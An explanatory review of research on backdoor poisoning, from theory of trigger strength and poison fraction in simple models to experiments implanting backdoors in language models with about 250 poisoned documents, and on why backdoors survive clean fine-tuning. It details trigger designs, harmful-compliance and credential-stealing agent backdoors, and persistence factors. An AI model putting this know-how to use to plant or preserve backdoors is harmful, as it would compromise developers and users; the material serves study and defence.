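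Seddik and Seddik compare a lazy version of the neuron with one that learns features. They represent the lazy regime by setting β to zero, which leaves the linear classifier. They justify this by showing that a direction chosen at random and then frozen barely overlaps with the trigger when the input has many dimensions. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST picture, the typical overlap is about 1/28 of the maximum. In the feature-learning version, u points along the trigger, adjusted for the shape of the noise.

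The formulas are simplest if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the two centres, so that it has no effect on a clean model. Let S be the distance from either centre to the midpoint. The clean model has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For S = 1.5, the accuracy is 93.3%.

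### How the poison creates a detector

Suppose at first that there is very little poison. On points from the +1 cloud, the clean model's output averages S²/(1 + S²), with or without the trigger. The attacker's label is −1, so the average error on poisoned points is

r = −1 − S²/(1 + S²) = −(1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²),

which is about −1.69 for S = 1.5. Least-squares training responds by giving weight to any feature that helps to predict this error. If the feature is uncorrelated with those already in use, its weight is its covariance with the errors divided by its variance.

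Let t be an input's position along the trigger direction. It averages 0 on clean points and α on poisoned ones, which make up π/2 of the data. Its covariance with the errors is (π/2)αr and its variance is about 1, so the linear classifier gives it the weight (π/2)αr. A triggered test point has t ≈ α, and its output therefore changes by

(π/2)αr × α = (π/2)α²r.

The neuron uses t²/2 instead. On poisoned points, the average of this feature is higher than on clean ones by α²/2. Its variance is about 1/2, so its weight is β = (π/2)α²r. The output on a triggered test point changes by roughly

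(π/2)α²r × α²/2 = (π/4)α⁴r.

The trigger's strength, α, affects both the weight that training assigns to a feature and the size of that feature at test time. A linear feature therefore has an effect proportional to α², and a squared feature has an effect proportional to α⁴.

Without poison, β is zero, so the poison alone creates the detector. Because the neuron squares its input, it also responds to a shift of the same size in the opposite direction, although no poisoned example contained such a shift.

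### The two scaling laws

These effects can't grow forever, because the weights stop growing once the model fits the poisoned points. Seddik and Seddik solve for the weights exactly and then let π shrink while α grows. The attack success rate approaches

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × e/(e + 2)), with e = πα², for the linear model, and

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × q/(q + 4)), with q = πα⁴, for the feature-learning one.

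An attacker with less poison must therefore use a stronger trigger to keep the same success rate. In the linear model, πα² must stay constant, so α grows as π^(−1/2). In the feature-learning model, πα⁴ must stay constant, so α grows only as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear model but only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times stronger in the feature-learning model.

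The formulas give the following strengths for a 50% success rate when S = 1.5, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Poisoned share of the +1 class (π) | Linear model | Feature-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 37 | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 12.9 |

An auditor relying on the linear model would overestimate the necessary trigger by a factor of about 3 at 1% and about 9 at 0.01%. Seddik and Seddik warn that audits based on lazy models may therefore underestimate attackers.

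If the noise differs between directions, the trigger's effect depends on its strength relative to the noise in its direction. A trigger hidden in a direction where clean data vary widely therefore has to be stronger. Seddik and Seddik remark that such a trigger is easier to implant, but their formulas imply the opposite.

### Clean accuracy and the ceiling

Neither version loses much accuracy on clean data. For small π, the change in average clean accuracy is proportional to π², so 1% poison has almost no effect. This is partly because the extra −1 labels make the model slightly more likely to answer −1, which lowers accuracy on the +1 class and raises it on the −1 class, and these changes cancel in the average. For S = 1.5 and π = 1%, accuracy on each class changes by about 0.3 percentage points. A tester could in principle notice this by checking the classes separately, but would need a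 very large test set.

The attack success rate stays below 100% however strong the trigger is. With a very strong trigger, the average output on triggered points approaches −1, the attacker's label, but noise along the line between the two centres still makes some outputs positive. For small π, the upper limit on the success rate is Φ((1 + S²)/S) in both versions, or about 98.5% for S = 1.5. This limit offers little protection, since (1 + S²)/S is always at least 2, which puts the limit at 97.7% or higher.

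### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on a synthetic dataset and on pairs of classes from three image collections: threes and eights from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and covariance of the pictures in each pair, drew 10,000 points from Gaussian distributions with those properties, poisoned them, and trained the neuron on these points instead of the pictures themselves. The trigger pointed in the direction in which the data varied most.

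They varied π from 1% to 36% and searched for the trigger strength that gave success rates of 60% and 90%. On all four datasets, the strength grew with an exponent close to −1/2 in the linear model and −1/4 in the feature-learning one. These are the results for π = 1%:

| Data | Success at α = 1 (learned / linear) | Success at α = 5 (learned / linear) | Clean accuracy (learned / linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
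| Synthetic | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% | 93% / 93% |
| MNIST | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% | 97% / 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% | 97% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% | 71% / 66% |

The linear model's success rates at α = 1 are close to its ordinary error rates (15% on MNIST, for example), so they show no sign of a backdoor. Increasing π to 5% changed clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either model.

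According to the theory, the two versions should be equally accurate on clean data, but on MNIST images the feature-learning version was 12 points more accurate. It apparently had an advantage unrelated to the poison, so the gap between 97% and 15% may not be due to trigger detection alone. On the synthetic data, the clean accuracies match, and the advantage of feature learning is smaller but still clear at α = 5.

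Seddik and Seddik also trained an ordinary network in two ways, with its features nearly frozen and with them free to change. On all four datasets and at every poison fraction tested, a weaker trigger was enough to attack the network whose features could change. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond one neuron, but it doesn't establish the exponents for larger networks.

### Does lazy training resist backdoors?

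The clearest proofs of spectral bias, such as those of Basri and colleagues, assume the lazy regime. Seddik and Seddik's model suggests that a network that learns its features may resist backdoors less than those proofs imply. But Basri and colleagues calculate how long a network takes to learn each frequency, whereas Seddik and Seddik calculate the best weights, not how long gradient descent takes to find them. Their linear model has no squared feature, so it needs a strong trigger however long it trains.

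A lazy network may also have many more features than a linear classifier. If its fixed features included every product of two inputs, it would already contain the squared trigger feature. With unlimited data, the calculation above would then give an effect proportional to α⁴ without feature learning. But such a network would probably need more data, since 784 pixels have 307,720 such products (counting squares). Seddik and Seddik don't consider this case, but it suggests that their square-root law does not apply to all lazy training.

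The feature-learning version is idealised too, because it starts with the neuron pointing at the trigger. To test this assumption, Seddik and Seddik trained the direction along with the other parameters, using π = 10% and S = 1.5. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at α = 4 and 64% at α = 16. In both cases the success rate was within three percentage points of the highest possible with any direction.

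A partial overlap can be enough, because the squared feature contributes more than the linear one once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% for π = 1% and 10% for π = 0.01%. But the check used far more poison than a stealthy attack would. With less poison, the pull towards the trigger would be weaker, and gradient descent might take much longer to find the direction.

### A fixed number of poisoned examples

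Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly changes with the size of its training set. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for this finding, but their formula implies a near-constant number only if the trigger gets stronger as the dataset grows. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, π is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so α must grow as the fourth root of that size to keep πα⁴ constant. A dataset 10,000 times larger needs a trigger 10 times stronger. If the attacker can't strengthen the trigger, the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

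The number grows because clean points also vary along the trigger direction. The detector therefore sometimes changes the output on clean points by accident, and these errors add up as the clean dataset grows. If clean data never varied in that direction, the detector would cause no such errors, and the amount of clean data might not matter.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, had already analysed this situation. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every clean picture. A linear classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its answer on any clean picture, so the weight can be chosen to change its answer on pictures where the pixel isn't black. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom by "memorization capacity", the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all outside the clean data, to which the models in a class can assign any combination of labels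 while still classifying clean data correctly.

They proved that a backdoor attack is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is of the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear.

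The theorem covers any learner that fits its training data perfectly, regardless of how it selects among the functions that fit. A soft bias therefore gives no protection once the attacker has supplied this many examples. But large neural networks have very large VC dimensions, so the formula can require millions of poisoned examples where real attacks succeed with hundreds. Simplicity bias may explain part of the difference, if it leads a network to learn the trigger instead of memorising each poisoned example.

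Manoj and Blum work out the capacity in several cases:

- If clean data occupy s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, the capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random trigger direction is likely to work, so the attacker need not know anything about the clean data.
- If clean data fill a convex region and the classifier is linear with its boundary through the origin, the capacity is zero and no attack can succeed.
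- Suppose the true function on an interval changes sign s times, and the learner can represent functions with up to d sign changes. The capacity is at least half of d − s, rounded down.

The limit on sign changes strictly restricts how often a function can go up and down, much like a cap on its frequency. An isolated exception uses two sign changes, one to enter it and one to leave. Two spare sign changes are therefore enough for a backdoor, and to prevent one, a developer would have to set the limit very close to what the true function needs.

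A limit on slope can be more useful against small triggers. Suppose clean points have outputs of at least +1 or at most −1, and no trigger moves a point by more than a distance γ. To learn the trigger, a linear model has to change its output by at least 2 within that distance, which requires a slope of at least 2/γ. Manoj and Blum proved that a model with slope at most 1/γ can't fit the poisoned data perfectly, given enough clean and poisoned examples. The developer could detect the poison from this failure to fit, but only if they know that the clean classes are far enough apart for such a gentle slope. An attacker could avoid the limit by using a larger trigger.

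### Why some kernels are easier to backdoor

Lazy models can also be very vulnerable, depending on their kernel. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) studied the neural tangent kernel, which supplies the entries of H, the table of influences in the sine-wave calculation. Hayase and Oh trained a WideResNet to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10 and calculated the kernel from the trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of a few poisoned images until regression with that kernel gave the target label to trucks with the trigger, a pattern of faint stripes.

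The pictures also worked on the real network. Ten of them produced a success rate of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten ordinary pictures with the trigger added. Thirty produced 90.7%, about the same as 300 ordinary pictures with the trigger.

The choice of kernel mattered a great deal. When Hayase and Oh designed ten pictures with the kernel of an untrained network, the success rate on the real network was only 11.3%. With the theoretical kernel of an infinitely wide network, it was 23.1%. They conclude that these kernels model training less accurately. Both kernels describe a network that has not learned any features, so results from the strictly lazy regime may be a poor guide to how easily someone can poison a working classifier.

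For comparison, Hayase and Oh attacked the Laplace kernel, a standard measure of similarity that decays exponentially with distance. On the data used to design the attacks, ten optimised pictures succeeded only 11% of the time against the Laplace kernel, while a single picture succeeded 100% of the time against the neural tangent kernel. Accuracy on clean pictures was 93% for both kernels. On new pictures, regression with the neural tangent kernel and one poisoned example gave the target label 85.2% of the time.

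Their explanation is that a training example has more influence on distant inputs under the neural tangent kernel. They illustrate this with 402 clean points in two long rows, one per class, and a single poisoned point near the middle of one row. The trigger moves points out of the plane containing both rows. Under the Laplace kernel, the poisoned point changed the answer for only one triggered point, and its effect was negligible more than 10 units away. Under the neural tangent kernel, it changed the answers along the whole row, up to 100 units away.

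Spectral bias seems to explain little of this difference. Earlier work had shown that the two kernels are equivalent when all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. Basri and colleagues measured the bias on circles and spheres, where the two kernels should have much the same preference for low frequencies. Two kernels can therefore have a similar preference on the sphere but differ greatly in how well they resist a backdoor elsewhere.

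Hayase and Oh also found that, with fewer poisoned pictures, the best attack used a fainter trigger in training, while the test trigger stayed the same. Suppose the training trigger is s times as strong as the test trigger. To fit the poisoned picture exactly, the model must change its answer over a fraction s of the distance, so it learns a steeper slope. In a first-order approximation, the effect of the full trigger is proportional to 1/s, so halving the training trigger's strength doubles the effect.

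Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and testing, so their scaling laws don't cover this option. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) treats the two strengths separately in regularised linear models. A stronger training trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to classify, which can reduce their influence, while a weak one may have too little effect on the model. Seddik and Seddik's linear model has the same trade-off. For small π, its weight on the trigger direction is proportional to πα/(1 + πα²/2), which is largest at α = √(2/π), or about 14 standard deviations when π = 1%. If the test trigger is fixed, strengthening the training trigger beyond that point weakens the attack.

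## Language models pretrained with 250 poisoned documents

Language models train on so much text that even a small fraction of it can be more documents than an attacker could plausibly plant. If every attack had to poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would give developers some protection. Souly and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

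The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

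Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise.

To test for this, the researchers had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger. They compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

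The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, whose data included one poisoned document per billion tokens. The backdoor also appeared after each model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, a pattern that was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

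Larger models learn more from each example, so their size might have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text are evidence against this, because they varied the clean data fourfold without changing the model. Fine-tuning experiments extended that range to a hundredfold.

### Switching to German

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They inserted three invented Latin-sounding words into each poisoned passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

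The researchers resumed training from the halfway point with poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen. The attack needed more passages when they were packed densely into the same batches, and the researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

In another test, they took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into the original run of 143,000 and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had read four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches hold about 4,100 passages, far more than 250, so the number of poisoned passages needed stays constant as clean text increases but differs between behaviours and ways of delivering the poison.

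### Near-trigger accuracy

The protective argument concerns exceptions with sharp boundaries, and the Pythia experiments measured how sharp the backdoor's boundary was. Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model does *not* switch language when the input contains a phrase that looks similar to the trigger but is different. A model that had learned to switch to German after any strange Latin words would score badly.

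Near-trigger accuracy stayed high when poisoned and clean passages were mixed. Batches of only poisoned passages lowered it somewhat, but it soon returned to almost 100% once clean training resumed. The poisoning never affected the model's behavior on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The network had therefore learned to treat two similar phrases very differently. The frequency measurements on the poisoned text classifier did not cover this kind of sharp change in response.

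The temporary drop is consistent with the network learning a broad version of the rule first and narrowing it later. If so, the preference for smooth functions made the backdoor less precise at first but didn't prevent it. The drop measures the rule's boundary only roughly, though, because it depends on which lookalike phrases the testers choose.

The backdoor faded slowly with clean training. The researchers trained the model on five poisoned batches at step 142,000, then on clean text for the remaining thousand or so steps. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. In longer runs, the speed of decay depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three mixtures to compare and did not draw a general rule.

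### A hundredfold more clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with the trigger. The data combined harmless instructions with equal numbers of harmful requests that had the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and harmful requests that lacked it, paired with refusals. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests and refused every request without a trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

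The researchers repeated the harmful-request attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They also implanted the backdoor that makes a model switch to German. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

"Near-constant" is more accurate than "constant". The researchers searched for simple equations to fit their results, and in both fine-tuning settings the number of poisoned examples needed grew as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo implies that a hundred times as much data requires only about five more poisoned examples. They found no dependence on dataset size for Pythia. They warn that many other equations would fit such a limited range.

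The learning rate (the size of each training step) and the order of the training examples mattered much more than the volume of clean data. For the German backdoor, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. With Llama, 20 poisoned examples could work at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, apparently because the clean examples in between had made the model harder to poison.

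### Later tests of the count

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with poisoned examples that contained no harmful answers. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each with the reply "Sure". Beyond about 50 such examples, the models said "Sure" to nearly every triggered request, largely regardless of dataset size (1,000 to 10,000 examples). The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure".

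A few more poisoned examples can sharply increase a backdoor's success rate. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which examined small add-on modules for language models, 15 poisoned examples had a barely detectable effect, 19 produced a backdoor that worked about half the time, and 23 produced one that worked over 90% of the time. The reported poisoning percentages imply that the dataset always had about 550 examples, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the dataset.

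In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently across 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a model an unrequested action that depended on the date. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that could operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned documents, it had no successes at any model size, even when a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

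| Behaviour | When the poison was added | Number of poisoned examples and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 failed, 250 worked | Souly and colleagues |
| German replies (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Fine-tuning | 50–90 gave over 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Replying "Sure" | Fine-tuning | About 50 gave nearly 100% | Tan and colleagues |
| Unrequested action | Fine-tuning | Below 750 never worked, about 1,000 often did | Pallakonda and colleagues |
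| Running a command | Pretraining, measured after clean post-training | 250 gave 0%, 2,500 gave at most 1.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned documents could give very different results. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and at a higher dose, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so chance could explain much of the difference. It is unclear from the experiment whether the behaviour was harder to learn or post-training removed it. Either way, 250 is not a general figure, and Anthropic, which carried out the original study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limited its claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

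### Density multiplied by time

Souly and colleagues do not derive the near-constant count of poisoned documents from a theory, and their experiments were not designed to test the two explanations that other work suggests.

One starts from the result of Basri and colleagues that the time to learn a pattern grows as one over the density of the data there. Suppose n of the N training documents contain the trigger, so their density is n/N. Measure training time by the number of documents processed, and let C stand for the difficulty of the behaviour. The time needed is then

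C ÷ (n/N) = C × N/n.

A single pass through the data provides N documents' worth of training. That is enough if N is at least C × N/n, which simplifies to

n ≥ C.

In a single pass over the data, a model trains on each poisoned document once, however large the dataset is. Poisoned documents were about 22 times as sparse in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data as in the smallest model's, but training on the usual amount of text for its size also took about 22 times as long. If this explanation is right, the backdoor should also appear after the same number of poisoned documents in each model, as it roughly did. With several passes over the data, the relevant number would be the number of distinct poisoned documents times the number of passes, so an attacker might need fewer distinct documents.

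The argument applies Basri and colleagues' theorem far beyond the idealised two-layer network it covers. The calculation also assumes that C is the same for every model size and that the model forgets nothing between poisoned documents, but Pythia did forget, although slowly. And if learning speed were proportional to the learning rate, a sixteenfold increase in the rate should have cut the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 16, but for GPT-3.5-turbo the number fell by a factor of 4.5.

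*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by assuming that each of k poisoned examples gives the model an independent push, on average towards the attacker's answer. The chance that the attack fails then falls exponentially with k, while the loss of accuracy on clean data grows only with the share of data that is poisoned. But this result depends mostly on the assumption, which lets each push keep its strength however much clean data there is.

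### The cost of stating a rule

The other explanation treats learning as compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine sending someone the labels for a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model that predicts the labels, then supplies whatever information the model gets wrong or leaves uncertain. An ideal learner chooses the model with the smallest value of

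(bits to describe the model) + N × (average excess bits per example),

where the excess is measured against the true probabilities. A complicated rule is a poor choice for a small dataset, but it becomes worthwhile once the savings on the examples exceed the cost of describing it.

Now compare an ordinary model with one that has an added trigger rule. Describing the rule costs K extra bits, and it saves s bits on each poisoned example. It makes no difference to clean examples, because they never contain the trigger. The average saving over all the data is (n/N) × s, and multiplying by N gives n × s. The ideal learner therefore adopts the rule when

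n > K/s.

The gibberish backdoor can serve as an example, with invented numbers. A model that doesn't expect gibberish might waste 10 bits on each random token until the context makes the change obvious, perhaps after ten tokens. A rule that predicts gibberish straight after the trigger would then save 100 bits per document. Suppose the rule takes 15,000 bits to describe:

- With 100 poisoned documents, it saves 10,000 bits, which is 5,000 too few.
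- With 250, it saves 25,000 bits and comes out 10,000 ahead.

These totals are the same whether there are a million clean documents or a hundred million. The break-even point is 150 documents only because the numbers were chosen to put it between 100 and 250. Nobody has measured K for a real backdoor, so the example shows why the count could be constant but can't predict its value.

Marty and colleagues tested the general idea on pictures of digits with coloured ink and small watermarks. The watermarks helped predict the label, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The theory predicts that a network will not use such watermarks until it has enough data, and the researchers report that networks moved between features in the order an ideal compressor would. They conclude that limiting the data can sometimes prevent a network from learning an unreliable feature. In their setting,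 every new picture had a watermark, so more data also meant more evidence for the watermark rule. By contrast, more clean text adds no evidence for or against a trigger it doesn't contain.

Real training differs from ideal compression. The learning rate and the order of the examples both affected Souly and colleagues' results, but neither affects the length of a description. How much a network must learn to follow a rule also depends on what it can already do, so a model that can already write German only has to learn when to use it.

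The cancellation fails if the trigger also appears in clean text. Each appearance would add to the penalty on the rule, and a larger dataset would contain more of them. The single neuron's fourth-root law arises for a similar reason, because the neuron's clean data vary along the trigger direction.

Poison without a trigger also competes directly with clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted pretraining text damaged a model's predictions on clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share. In Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues' *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison promoted one of two entities in every context. In the smallest model, the shift towards that entity grew from 3.0 percentage points with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned to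 18.6 points with 0.1%. The amount of poison rose along with its share, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

### When clean data strengthen the backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. But when they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the resulting model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

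Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and models trained on twenty times as many lists produced German at most 4% of the time. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed. In a related experiment with old-fashioned bird names, using 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, with the total number of examples fixed, cut the effect from 77% to 8%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that penalizes large weights. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so German could go with either one. Suppose the task's signal is three times as strong as the trigger's. If their weights are a and b, fitting the poisoned data requires 3a + b = 1. The weights that satisfy this with the smallest a² + b² are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A question that mentions Michael but doesn't involve numbers therefore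 gets a response of only 0.1. Clean lists add the requirement 3a = 0, so a must be 0 and b must be 1.

The preference for small weights is a soft bias. It hinders the backdoor at first, but only because the poisoned data are ambiguous, and the clean data remove that ambiguity. Clean data also strengthened a backdoor in a small classifier of handwritten digits. With 500 poisoned pictures, a white patch made the classifier mislabel digits of other classes 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the poisoned digits without the patch, the rate was 60.5%.

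In compression terms, a model that sees little clean data may do best with a simple rule that ignores the trigger. Clean examples take extra bits to encode under that rule, so with enough of them, a more specific rule that depends on the trigger compresses the data better. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly found that adding clean data made the backdoor better hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of their backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models did so on no more than 2% of inputs.

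This is compatible with the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. Souly and colleagues' models always had plenty of clean text for comparison, and in the Llama experiments every poisoned request was matched by a request without the trigger that was answered with a refusal. The number needed may stay nearly constant only when the training data includes enough clean examples to contrast with the poisoned ones.

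### The failure at 100 documents

None of the 24 models that received 100 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. They could have represented it, because they had the same designs as the models that learned it from 250. Their failure is the effect of a soft bias in the broad sense, because without enough evidence, training settled on a function with no exception for the trigger. It is less clear how much of this comes from a preference for simple functions, since any learner needs some evidence and the learning rate alone can change the number of poisoned documents needed severalfold.

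The bias therefore means that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned documents to implant a backdoor, but that number is small. The 250 documents that were enough contain about as much text as three or four novels. A developer can't raise the minimum much by collecting more clean data, and collecting from more sources gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. The table suggests that the minimum rises for more complicated behaviour, although those experiments also differed in their models, training methods and measures of success. For backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, the minimum stayed between 100 and 250 documents up to 13 billion parameters, the largest size that Souly and colleagues trained.

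## Backdoors that survive later clean training

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. By the compression argument, a learner starting from scratch on clean data would leave out the trigger rule, because the rule takes bits to describe and no longer saves any. Gradient descent instead starts from the poisoned parameters and changes them to lower the loss on the new data, so the backdoor disappears only if those changes happen to damage it.

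### Why clean data can leave a trigger alone

The single neuron that detects a 20-bit trigger gives an exact example. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = g(x) + a × h(x),

where g is the ordinary classifier, h is the neuron's output and a is the weight that carries it to the network's output. On any string without the trigger, the neuron's input is −1 or lower, so the ReLU outputs zero. Let e be the rate at which the loss on a clean example changes with f.

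- The gradient for a is e × h(x), which is zero because h(x) is zero.
- The gradient for the neuron's i-th input weight is e × a × (slope of the ReLU) × xᵢ. This is also zero, because the ReLU is flat below zero. The same goes for the neuron's bias term.

Training on clean data leaves the backdoor's trigger detector unchanged, no matter how long the training lasts. Removing the detector would make the network simpler but would not lower the loss on clean data.

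*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) found that triggered inputs to backdoored classifiers activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs, and used this to explain why backdoors can survive fine-tuning on clean data. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a way to detect backdoors, also attributes the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to clean data not activating the backdoor. In the *Fine-Pruning* experiments, fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of a road-sign attack only from 99% to 92%, and that of a speech attack from 77% to 43.5%, but it eliminated a face-recognition attack that had worked every time. Fine-tuning could not have changed the backdoor neurons in the face-recognition network if they had been completely dormant on clean data.

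The group also built backdoors that used the same neurons as ordinary recognition, where gradients from clean data should reach them. On road signs, fine-tuning worked much better against these backdoors than against the earlier ones, cutting the attack success rate from 90% to 42%. On speech it worked slightly worse than before, cutting the rate from 78% to 52%. Dormant neurons therefore only partly explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning.

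Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, including those of neurons that are idle on the clean data, which directly favours a simpler network. The fraction is the learning rate times a chosen coefficient, and fine-tuning generally uses low learning rates. Hu and colleagues, who poisoned the pretraining data of command-line agents, used a coefficient of 0.1 in pretraining and zero in the first two stages of clean post-training. If they had kept it at 0.1 during supervised fine-tuning, the roughly 11,200 steps at their learning rates would have shrunk each idle weight by only about 2%.

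### How clean training wears a backdoor down

In a large language model, triggered and ordinary inputs pass through many of the same weights, so clean training can damage a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the effect of a single small training step with a first-order approximation:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_b · G_c).

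The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's output a high probability on triggered inputs. G_b is the gradient of that loss, G_c is the gradient of the clean loss, and η is the learning rate. A training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor if G_b and G_c point in similar directions, weakens it if they point in opposing directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular.

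Zhan and colleagues tested this on software-engineering agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A code comment triggered a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. At the start, the clean gradient pointed slightly against the backdoor in all three models. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated successful solutions, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. The 7-billion-parameter model, where the attack still succeeded most often, had also started with the strongest backdoor and the least opposition between the gradients, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

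Further comparisons separated the two factors more carefully. Among versions of the model whose clean and backdoor gradients were almost perpendicular, the success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. A stronger backdoor is one with a lower backdoor loss, which can keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%. So even a tester who knew the trigger could not tell from a perfect success rate how long the backdoor would last.

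Backdoors that fire only on their trigger may also last longer than those that often fire without it. Two altered versions of the 7-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, and both lost the backdoor within one pass through the clean data. Misbehaviour on clean inputs raises the clean loss, so gradient descent tends to remove it. However, the clean gradient also opposed the backdoor in both versions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

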